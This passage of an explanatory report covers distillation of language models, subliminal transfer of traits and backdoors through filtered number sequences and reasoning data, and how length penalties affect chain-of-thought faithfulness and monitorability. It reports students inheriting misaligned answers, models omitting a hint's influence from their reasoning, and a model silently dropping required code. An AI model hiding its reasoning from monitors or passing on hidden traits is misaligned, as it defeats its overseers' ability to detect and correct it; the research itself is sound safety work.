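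Gopalan and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that DPO had let companies and open-source developers train models quickly without the extra resources RLHF requires. Deng and colleagues described GRPO as widely adopted for reasoning tasks. Developers can use both methods, since DPO learns from preferences and GRPO can learn from answers checked for correctness. When GRPO uses a learned reward, as in DeepSeek-R1's training for helpfulness, it is closer to RLHF than to DPO.

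## Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer who already has a strong model can avoid much of the time and compute that reinforcement learning takes by distilling that model into a smaller one. In the baseline approach, reinforcement learning rewards a small reasoning model for its own correct answers. Distillation replaces that reward with a measure of how closely the small model, called the student, matches the strong one, called the teacher.

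### Three ways to imitate a teacher

In the simplest method, the teacher writes a response y to each prompt x, and the student learns to predict it. The loss is

−Σ log S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where S is the probability the student gives to token y_t after the prompt and the earlier tokens. This is the ordinary language-model loss applied to the teacher's text. It also works when the teacher is a commercial model that does not reveal its probabilities.

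If the developer can read the teacher's probabilities, T, the student can learn from every token the teacher might have written. At each position in the teacher's text, the loss is the forward KL divergence, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

KL(T‖S) = Σ T(v) log(T(v)/S(v))

Averaged over enough samples, the first loss equals this one plus a constant, so both have the same target, but a single sampled token gives a noisier signal.

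A student trained only on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which has the same form as the penalty in RLHF:

KL(S‖T) = Σ S(v) log(S(v)/T(v))

The direction matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Suppose the next word describes a sunset, there are three possible words, and the student can learn only one of two distributions:

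| | red | orange | green | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Student A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student B | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours A, because B almost never uses "orange", a word the teacher often uses. Reverse KL favours B, because A often uses "green", which the teacher avoids. Forward KL can therefore lead a small student to give answers its teacher would rarely give, while reverse KL can make it drop some of the teacher's good answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes reverse KL as "mode-seeking".

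Developers often combine these methods. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba first trained its smaller models on responses from larger ones, then had the smaller models write their own responses and trained them to match a teacher's probabilities. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for models that also process images. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), the student first trained on 20,000 of the teacher's solutions, using forward KL and the ordinary loss. It then trained on its own attempts, four for each of 50,000 prompts, using reverse KL.

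### Savings in compute

The Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters. Both runs started from a version already trained on responses from teacher models.

| Further training | AIME 2024 accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to the amount of feedback. For a 10,000-token response, reinforcement learning typically gives the model one reward, while distillation compares the model with the teacher at every token. The figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but one teacher can train many students.

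The reinforcement learning run is not a clean control because both runs began with a distilled model. DeepSeek made a closer comparison when it released R1, using the same 32-billion-parameter base model for both methods. The model trained on R1's responses scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) also compares the two approaches starting from the same student model. Its variant of on-policy distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 10% to over 41% in 150 updates. Reinforcement learning with GRPO reached about 25% after the same number of updates and 35% after 240. These comparisons establish the saving but measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the distilled models were less honest or less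 likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Inherited traits and new faults

A student may behave badly because its teacher does, or because imitation created a fault that the teacher lacks. The remedy depends on which it is. A better teacher would fix an inherited trait but might do nothing about a fault that comes from the method. Each claim needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Comparison run | Expected result in the comparison run |
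|---|---|---|
| Distillation has a side effect | The same base model trained directly on the task | The behaviour is rarer |
| The student inherited the behaviour | The same student distilled from a similar teacher without it | The behaviour is rarer |
| Distillation created the behaviour | Both of these runs | The behaviour is as common with the other teacher, but rarer after direct training |

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ordinary on-policy distillation at first improved a 0.6-billion-parameter student on a set of logic puzzles, but then caused its performance to collapse. The student recovered but was still worse than its teacher. With a new variant of on-policy distillation, the student ended up better than the teacher.

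*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) shows why the second comparison matters. Researchers distilled students on-policy from teachers that preferred a particular animal. After about 5,000 samples, every student had inherited the preference, giving that animal a higher probability than its control did. The students also became worse at predicting ordinary text, by 0.43 to 0.47 nats per token (a 54% to 60% rise in perplexity). But the controls got worse by about the same amount, so this damage came from distilling a fine-tuned teacher, regardless of which animal the teacher preferred.

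Sampling can also lose rare content. If a teacher uses a phrase once in 10,000 responses, a set of 5,000 responses has about a 61% chance of omitting it. A student trained on that set may never use the phrase, and a model trained on the student's responses has even less chance of learning it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes this gradual loss, called model collapse, from inherited traits. Model collapse builds up over several generations of models, and developers can limit it by keeping enough human-written data in each training set.

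### Traits passed through number sequences

The best evidence of inheritance comes from experiments whose training data has no visible connection to the inherited trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this kind of inheritance subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that told it to love owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They collected 30,000 responses, removed those that did not fit a strict number format, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those 10,000 responses, without the system prompt.

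The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time after. Students shifted towards the teacher's preference for all ten animals and trees in the main experiment. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no system prompt did not show comparable shifts, and numbers from teachers with other preferences did not make students choose owls more often. These controls show that the preference came from the teacher and not from training on numbers in general.

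The researchers also tested a more harmful trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. Earlier work had found that this training makes a model give harmful answers on many other subjects. They then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number sequences this teacher generated. Students trained on the filtered sequences gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, against less than 1% for students of two control teachers.

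In another test, the same teachers wrote out their reasoning on grade-school math problems. The researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that another model rated even slightly misaligned, which removed 56% of the insecure-code teacher's responses. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

Students mostly did not pick up a teacher's preferences when the two had different base models. GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass preferences to GPT-4.1 or Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, but they reportedly started from the same parameters. The failed transfer between other models suggests that the number sequences did not contain a subtle reference to owls, since those models should have been able to learn from it too. Showing the sequences to GPT-4.1 nano in its prompt, without training, also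 had no effect.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, θ₀. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on any loss L_T, such as one that is lower for models that prefer owls. This changes its parameters by −ε∇L_T(θ₀), where ε is the step size. The student then takes one gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs, using squared error or cross-entropy. Either the student's step is at right angles to the teacher's or, if the steps are small enough, it also lowers L_T.

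The reason is easiest to see for a model with one output and squared error. If g is the gradient of the output for some input, the teacher's step εd changes that output by about ε(g·d). To match that change, the student takes a step proportional to (g·d)g. The dot product of the student's step with d is proportional to (g·d)², which is never negative.

Suppose the model has two parameters and d is (2, 1). For one number prompt, g is (1, −1), so g·d is 1 and the student moves in proportion to (1, −1). For another, g is (1, 1), so g·d is 3 and the student moves in proportion to (3, 3). The moves add up to (4, 2), which points exactly in the teacher's direction, even though neither prompt is about owls.

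If the teacher and student start from different parameters, their outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to the trait. The student mostly learns those differences, so its training step may not lower L_T.

The experiments did not meet all the theorem's conditions. The fine-tuned teachers and the students both trained for many steps, and the students learned from sampled, filtered text instead of full probabilities. The theorem also doesn't give a minimum size for the effect.

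In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over many training steps in a small network. Their teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to match these extra outputs on images of random noise, but it still recognized 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give about 10%.

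During this training, the gradient for matching the extra outputs was almost at right angles to the gradient for recognizing digits. Their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps. The transfer came from many small updates towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

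In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analysed the same kind of network mathematically. According to their formula, transfer increases with the number of extra outputs because a few outputs can carry only part of what the teacher learned. Over many steps, the formula gains other terms, but the term that guarantees improvement remains.

### How language models pick up a trait

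In language models, the trait seems to correspond to a simple internal change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes most of the effect to a steering vector, a direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote its responses largely prevented the trait from transferring, even with the system prompt in place.

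Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how much more likely each number sequence was under the biased system prompt than under neutral ones. This difference correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of a single training step. But when they sorted the sequences into ten groups and trained a student on each, the average difference in each group correlated strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with the student's movement towards the trait over 200 steps.

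Transfer is more reliable for some models and traits than for others. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a system prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed to transfer the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors (behaviours that a trigger sets off) can also transfer. In one experiment, the teacher learned an arbitrary mapping from 50,000 examples, and a student acquired some of this ability from unrelated data.

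Training settings explain some of the disagreement. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

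Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when it used 500,000 sequences. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have the same effect, so the variety of the data mattered more than the number of steps. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the update favours simple solutions, and that learning a general liking for cats is simpler than memorizing thousands of sequences. They also warn that questions asking for a one-word answer can miss a trait. Many students named "Qwen", the name of the model, as their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

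### Blocking or finding a hidden trait

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) proposes liminal training, which adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the base model's predictions and the student's. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then declines to zero. The table gives average changes from the base model, in percentage points, across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

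| Training | Probability of the teacher's animal, number data | Probability of the teacher's animal, reasoning data | Math accuracy, reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Biased teacher | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Biased teacher, liminal training | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

On average, liminal training removed most of the transfer and kept nearly all the gain in mathematics. Llama-3-8B was an exception, whose mathematics gain was 7.3 points smaller than with ordinary distillation. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the network's layers worked less consistently.

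Liminal training was much less effective in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, lowering the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. The student caught up as the penalty declined. Feng and colleagues found that transfer was stronger with penalties on changes to the weights, and with a larger β in DPO, which holds a model closer to its starting point. Liminal training directly opposes the small shifts in number predictions that carry the trait, while a weight penalty limits only the total change to the weights. This difference can't explain the DPO result, though, because β also limits changes in predictions. Developers therefore can't assume that keeping a student close to its base model will block a trait.

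A more targeted defence limits how far the student moves in the direction of a known trait. Liu and colleagues used this method to reduce the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. The method requires the developer to know which trait to look for.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, developed a method, STIFLE, that does not. The teacher generates data for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The method assumes that a hidden trait changes every copy by about the same amount, while useful skills change them by different amounts. It looks for the direction

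û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S here is the covariance matrix of the changes across tasks.

Suppose four copies move by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 1, 9 and 9 in the direction of a skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so a simple average mostly reflects the skill. Dividing each average by its variance (0.01 for the trait and 16 for the skill) gives 100 for the trait and about 0.3 for the skill, so the resulting estimate points almost entirely in the trait's direction.

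The formula returns a direction even if the teacher has no hidden trait. The developer then exaggerates the change in that direction and reads the model's answers to see the effect. In tests on seven tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the method found the teacher's animal preference, and removing that direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. The method could miss a trait that varies between tasks or that helps the model perform them.

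### How close the experiments are to ordinary practice

The main difference from distilling small models is that the teacher and student here share a base model. Qwen3's students are smaller than their teachers and have their own base models, so subliminal transfer from teacher to student should be weak. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer across models, and Feng and colleagues also found some weak transfer.

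A teacher and student are more likely to share a base when a company trains a new version of a model on an earlier version's outputs, a practice Cloud and colleagues describe as routine. A shared base doesn't always create a risk. For one training stage, the Qwen team trained its large model on reasoning examples that the same model had written, so the student already had any traits it could have picked up from the teacher.

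The teachers were also unusual, since an ordinary teacher does not have a system prompt telling it to think about owls all the time. The insecure-code teacher is more realistic, because nobody directly trained it to recommend violence, and a developer could produce a similar model by accident. Filtered reasoning on math problems is also close to the data developers use. But a real training set usually mixes many subjects and sources, which could dilute a hidden signal, and the experiments don't show how much of a trait would survive.

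### Evidence from ordinary distillation

In ordinary distillation, much of what the student copies is visible in the data. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the data barely covered, the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT.

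Those students had learned ChatGPT's confident style without the knowledge behind it. This fault was new in the students, because the same style was less misleading in ChatGPT, which had more knowledge. To show that distillation caused the fault, the researchers would have needed to train the same base models on answers from people, who can also write confidently about things the model hasn't learned. The accuracy of the models distilled from R1 shows that current students can gain real skill from their teachers, so the earlier result is a poor guide to them.

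A student model can also repeat statements that are true of its teacher but false of itself. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek-V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. Deliberate training on ChatGPT's outputs could explain this, but so could the many ChatGPT conversations on the web, which may end up in training data unintentionally. A developer could test whether distillation causes such errors by training copies of the same base model on the outputs of two teachers with different names. If the name a student gave changed with its teacher, the student would have learned it from the teacher's outputs. Most statements of this kind are easy to find and delete from the training data, unlike a preference hidden in sequences of numbers.

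*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model distilled from R1 was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from, but this comparison can't show why. The student may have inherited R1's weaker refusals. But fine-tuning can erode refusals even when the data is harmless, so reasoning examples from a more cautious teacher might have had the same effect. Reinforcement learning on the same problems might also have made the model less safe.

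In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, students trained on the control teachers' math reasoning gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. This is a little evidence that not all distillation on reasoning makes a model misaligned. But the tests used neutral questions, and a model that answers those well may still comply with harmful requests.

Distillation can also avoid passing on unwanted abilities. Developers sometimes use unlearning to suppress a model's dangerous knowledge, but a little further training often brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) distilled a model that had gone through unlearning into a student with random initial parameters. The student learned the teacher's useful behaviour, but the suppressed abilities were much harder to restore. A version that needs less compute starts the student as a copy of the teacher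 with noise added to its weights. Adding more noise makes the unlearning harder to undo but requires more training.

This fits the theorem, which guarantees hidden transfer only when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues caution that distillation might fail to remove unwanted properties if the two models share a similar base. A developer who starts the student from the teacher's base model to save compute may therefore lose some of this protection.

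## Length penalties and token limits on reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, whether they learned to do this through reinforcement learning or by imitating a teacher model. A model produces tokens one at a time, with a pass through the network for each, so a chain of thought of 5,000 tokens takes at least ten times as long as one of 500. Users have to wait while the model reasons, and the developer pays for the compute on every question.

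In training, the model makes many attempts at each problem. With 32 problems per step, 16 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt, a training step requires about 2.6 million tokens. Reducing the average attempt to 1,000 tokens would lower that to about half a million. The saving is large when generating attempts takes most of the energy, as it did with Olmo 3.

The reference objective rewards a correct answer however long the reasoning is. Developers change it by limiting the number of tokens or by giving shorter attempts a higher reward. The main worry is that these changes could weaken oversight. People and monitoring programs read chains of thought to find out why a model did something, but a reward that depends only on length and correctness gives no credit for a sentence that explains the model's choice without helping it reach the answer.

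### Three ways to reward shorter reasoning

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three published methods. In the formulas below, n is the length of an attempt in tokens, and c is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if wrong.

ThinkPrune stops every attempt at a fixed number of tokens and then checks the answer. An attempt that has not given an answer by then gets a reward of 0, even if it was about to give one.

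L1 puts a target length b in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and deducts points for missing it in either direction:

c − α|b − n|

The third method, from the developers of the Kimi models, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If the shortest has n_min tokens and the longest n_max, the method calculates

λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min)

A correct attempt gets 1 + βλ. A wrong attempt gets βλ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so it never earns a bonus for being short.

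Suppose two attempts are both correct, one with 1,000 tokens and the other with 5,000. Let α be 0.0003 and β be 0.5, and let the attempts at this problem range from 1,000 to 6,000 tokens. The rewards are:

| Reward | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only (reference objective) | 1 | 1 |
| Hard cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0 |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 1 | −0.2 |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 0.4 | 0.4 |
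| Relative to other attempts | 1.25 | 0.85 |

With the 1,000-token target, a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens would get 0, which is more than the correct answer of 5,000 tokens gets. The target reward with these values can therefore be higher for a short wrong answer than for a long correct one. This can't happen with the relative reward, because a correct attempt always gets at least 0.75.

The methods also differ in when they stop rewarding brevity. ThinkPrune stops once every attempt finishes within the cut-off, but the relative reward always favours the shorter of two correct attempts. If all 16 attempts at an easy problem are correct, the reference objective gives GRPO no training signal, but the relative reward still ranks the attempts by length. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the pressure towards brevity on such a problem is as strong with a small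 β as with a large one.

Developers can also begin training with a short token limit and raise it later, so that early attempts use less compute. In a hypothetical example, suppose attempts average half the limit. A run of 1,000 steps with a limit of 24,000 tokens then averages 12,000 tokens per attempt. If the limit is 8,000 for the first 600 steps, the average over the whole run falls to 7,200, a saving of 40%. The last stage has the same objective as a run with the long limit throughout, but early habits may persist, as with staged rewards for partial credit. A model that stopped checking its work to fit within 8,000 tokens may not start again when the limit is raised.

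### What the shorter reasoning saved

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied each of the three methods to three open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They trained with GRPO on 2,223 competition math problems, updating a small LoRA correction instead of all the weights. They tested the L1 models at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 settings across the nine trained models. The table shows accuracy and average reasoning length on the 500 math problems in MATH-500.

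| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92%, 4,406 tokens | 89%, 5,497 tokens | 92%, 5,050 tokens |
| Hard cut-off | 91%, 1,781 tokens | 93%, 1,061 tokens | 93%, 3,410 tokens |
| Relative to other attempts | 91%, 855 tokens | 90%, 893 tokens | 90%, 1,467 tokens |
| Target of 512 | 68%, 347 tokens | 69%, 436 tokens | 68%, 1,231 tokens |
| Target of 1,000 | 70%, 429 tokens | 75%, 752 tokens | 71%, 1,292 tokens |
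| Target of 3,000 | 87%, 2,687 tokens | 87%, 2,474 tokens | 67%, 1,422 tokens |

The hard cut-off and the relative reward shortened the reasoning by 32% to 84%, and accuracy never fell by more than 2 points. The models with target lengths lost much more accuracy at the shorter targets. Olmo 3 barely learned to follow its targets, and its reasoning was about the same length whether the prompt specified 512 or 3,000 tokens.

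### Predicting a model's other answers

Suppose a model concludes that a patient does not have diabetes and writes that the patient's glucose level decided the matter. If that is true, a reader should be able to guess what the model will conclude about a similar patient. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness in this way. They showed other language models a question and the trained model's answer, and had them predict its answer to a related question, first without its chain of thought and then with it. If a₀ and a₁ are the predictors' accuracy without and with the chain of thought, the score is

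(a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀)

For the original Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.8%. That is 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, for a score of about 30%. The questions came from seven datasets. Six ask for a prediction about a person, such as whether an employee will leave a job, and the seventh asks which group of people a self-driving car should spare. The scores were:

| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
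|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| Hard cut-off | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Relative to other attempts | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Target of 512 | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Target of 1,000 | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Target of 3,000 | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness was significantly lower than in the original model in 11 of the 15 settings. It stayed about the same with the hard cut-off on Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3, although their reasoning on these questions was 42% and 29% shorter. The 512-token target also left Qwen3-8B's score about the same. With the relative reward, that model's score rose, although its reasoning was 65% shorter, at about 350 tokens.

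Faithfulness fell mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. If a model answers yes to a question in six samples out of ten, nobody can predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good its explanation is. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the best score any predictor could reach. For Olmo 3 with the 3,000-token target, this best possible score fell from 73.0% to 47.1%. Drops in the best possible score accounted for more than half of the lost faithfulness in 8 of the 11 settings.

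Across all 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more closely with changes in consistency (ρ = 0.87) than with changes in reasoning length (ρ = 0.46). Olmo 3's faithfulness score fell by 18 points with the 3,000-token target, even though it wrote nearly three times as much as Qwen3-8B with the relative reward.

The largest losses were on the diabetes questions, where Olmo 3's faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8% with the 1,000-token target. The original model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. With the target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers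 no longer followed glucose reliably.

Other tasks showed the opposite effect. With the target-length method, Qwen3-4B became more consistent on questions about whether a bank's customers would accept an offer, and its faithfulness score rose by about 20 points.

The explanations also became less useful in some cases. Even before training, reading a model's reasoning made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate when a small change to the question changed the model's answer. After training, their accuracy on such questions fell by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. In one example from before training, Olmo 3 dismissed a patient's low genetic risk and wrote that glucose was what mattered, but it changed its answer for a patient who differed only in having medium genetic risk.

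All these comparisons are with the original models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not train a version that was rewarded only for correct answers, so some of the losses might have come from reinforcement learning on math problems rather than from length pressure. The hard cut-off runs partly substitute for this control, because they used the same problems and most of the same settings but put no length pressure on attempts that were already short. Faithfulness did not fall in two of these three runs, so reinforcement learning on these problems does not always reduce it.

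Lower ability is another possible cause, since a model that has become worse at a task may also answer less consistently. The target-length models lost math accuracy, and most also became less faithful. But the relative reward cut Qwen3-4B's faithfulness score by almost 10 points while its math accuracy stayed about the same.

### Detecting an outside influence

Monitorability concerns a narrower question, such as whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell that a hint changed the model's answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues took their measure of it from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 study by OpenAI researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues. The measure multiplies the fraction of cases a monitor correctly flags, out of those it should flag, by the fraction it correctly leaves unflagged, out of the rest. A monitor that flags every case or none scores 0, and one that guesses at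 random scores 0.25.

Correct detections are hard to count because a model may choose the hinted answer without needing the hint. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options when there is no hint, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted answer 85% of the time. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least that share gets full credit, and one that flags only half of the hinted answers scores 0.50 divided by 60/85, or about 0.71. The standard is lenient, since the hint caused 80/85, or 94%, of the hinted answers in this example.

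Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two tests. In the first, the model helped a user with a decision after seeing the user's views, either in a short profile or in material such as emails and browsing history. For example, it might assess clean-energy tax credits for someone whose history revealed their politics. In the second, it answered 150 medical exam questions with an added sentence favouring a wrong answer, such as a statement that most colleagues believe it. Another language model then read only the chain of thought and judged whether the added information had influenced the answer.

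Monitorability on the first test never fell by more than 0.08, although some models' reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains of thought usually began by summarizing the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views. Saying that an answer suits a left-leaning user takes only a sentence, so leaving it out would have made the reasoning only slightly shorter.

On the medical questions, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target all three models lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Losses tended to be larger when the reasoning was much shorter than the original model's, with a correlation of 0.68. The absolute length of the reasoning does not explain the losses, since Olmo 3 with the 512-token target scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B with the hard cut-off scored 0.83 with shorter reasoning.

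The shortened reasoning hid the influence in two ways. According to the monitor, Qwen3-8B with the 512-token target left the added sentence out of its reasoning in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence as confirmation of a conclusion supposedly reached on medical grounds, and the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A reader would then see the colleagues' opinion mentioned but have no reason to think it had decided the answer.

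The same trained model produced the results for all three targets, so the differences come from the instruction in the prompt. Qwen3-4B lost little monitorability when the prompt asked for 3,000 tokens. A developer who trains a model this way could ask for longer reasoning on questions where oversight matters most. Giving the original model the same instructions would show how much of the loss at 512 tokens comes from the training and how much from the request to be brief.

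Some models also became easier to mislead on the medical questions. Adding a sentence saying that doctors most often choose a certain wrong answer raised the original Olmo 3's probability of giving that answer by 0.25. The increase was 0.39 after training with the relative reward, but only 0.28 after training with the hard cut-off. The models did not become more inclined to adapt their answers to a user's views.

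These results also lack a control run trained only for correct answers, and such training can itself change monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked two models during training on automatically checked answers and found that the effect on monitorability depended on the training data. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in OpenAI's frontier models. Neither result shows how training only for correct answers would have affected the three models here.

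### A run without a length penalty

In early 2026, two researchers tested Qwen3-4B with the missing control. They trained it on about 2,400 math problems with the reward

c(1 − ασ(z))

where z is the attempt's length compared with the other correct attempts at the same problem, in standard deviations, and σ is the same function as in DPO. With α at 0.4, a correct attempt of average length gets 0.8, one that is a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.71. A wrong attempt gets 0. Setting α to zero gives the reference objective, and the researchers trained that version too. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up with and without the penalty.

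They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and tested some existing models that other researchers had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained with length penalties. They did not use the zero-penalty run in every test:

| Behaviour | Result with the length penalty | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Stating that the answer relied on a hint | More common | Zero-penalty run and original model |
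| Admitting the hint's influence when asked afterwards | More common | Original model |
| Counting spelling mistakes | Accuracy fell from 94% to 84% | Original model |
| Rewriting a piece of code in full | Often left out unchanged parts on two tasks | Zero-penalty run and original model |
| Refusing requests involving fraud or deception | More terse refusals, fewer explained ones | Zero-penalty run |
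| Answering everyday chat messages | No clear change | Zero-penalty run |

For the first test, the researchers added a hint to 5,000 multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. They measured how often the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer in cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. They called this share faithfulness, although it is closer to what Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured as monitorability. The share rose with the strength of the penalty, and the zero-penalty run suggests that the penalty itself contributed to the increase.

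A possible explanation is that the original model's shorter answers were already more candid, and the penalty just made short answers more common. To check this, the researchers calculated how candid the original model would have been if its answers had been as short as the trained model's. With the strongest penalty, the difference in length didn't account for about 59% of the increase in candour, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for that part.

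The spelling test used a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single mistake. The original model usually went through the text word by word. The model trained with the penalty sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once and missed the mistake. Telling it to work step by step brought back the original approach. Each model made only 100 attempts. There is also no result from the zero-penalty run, so reinforcement learning without the penalty might have had a similar effect.

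In the coding test, the model had to turn one method of a class (a bundle of related functions) into a standalone function and return the complete code. The comparison included the original model, the zero-penalty run, and a model trained for 100 steps with α at 0.4 and another 60 with α at 0.6. On two tasks, the penalized model made the requested change but often stopped copying the class at the place where the old method had been, leaving out code that needed no edits. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need a change, the model's performance recovered fully.

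Leaving out that code still broke the instruction to return all of it, and a language model that read the chain of thought could not detect the omission. So the penalty that made the model more open about hints also taught it a shortcut that did not show in its reasoning. The penalized model had trained for 60 more steps than the zero-penalty run, which makes the comparison less exact.

In the refusal test of 2,500 requests, all three models refused without an explanation more often after training, and with an explanation less often. How often they complied changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. A terse refusal saves tokens, so the shift towards unexplained refusals is a plausible effect of training for brevity, even though the training problems contained nothing to refuse. In everyday chat, 100 responses from each version of Qwen3-4B showed similar rates of false statements,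 confusion, rudeness and missing information.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The increase in candour seems to contradict a 2025 result from Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, who reported that a different length penalty, which they had developed, reduced faithfulness on questions with hints. They searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and counted any match as faithful.

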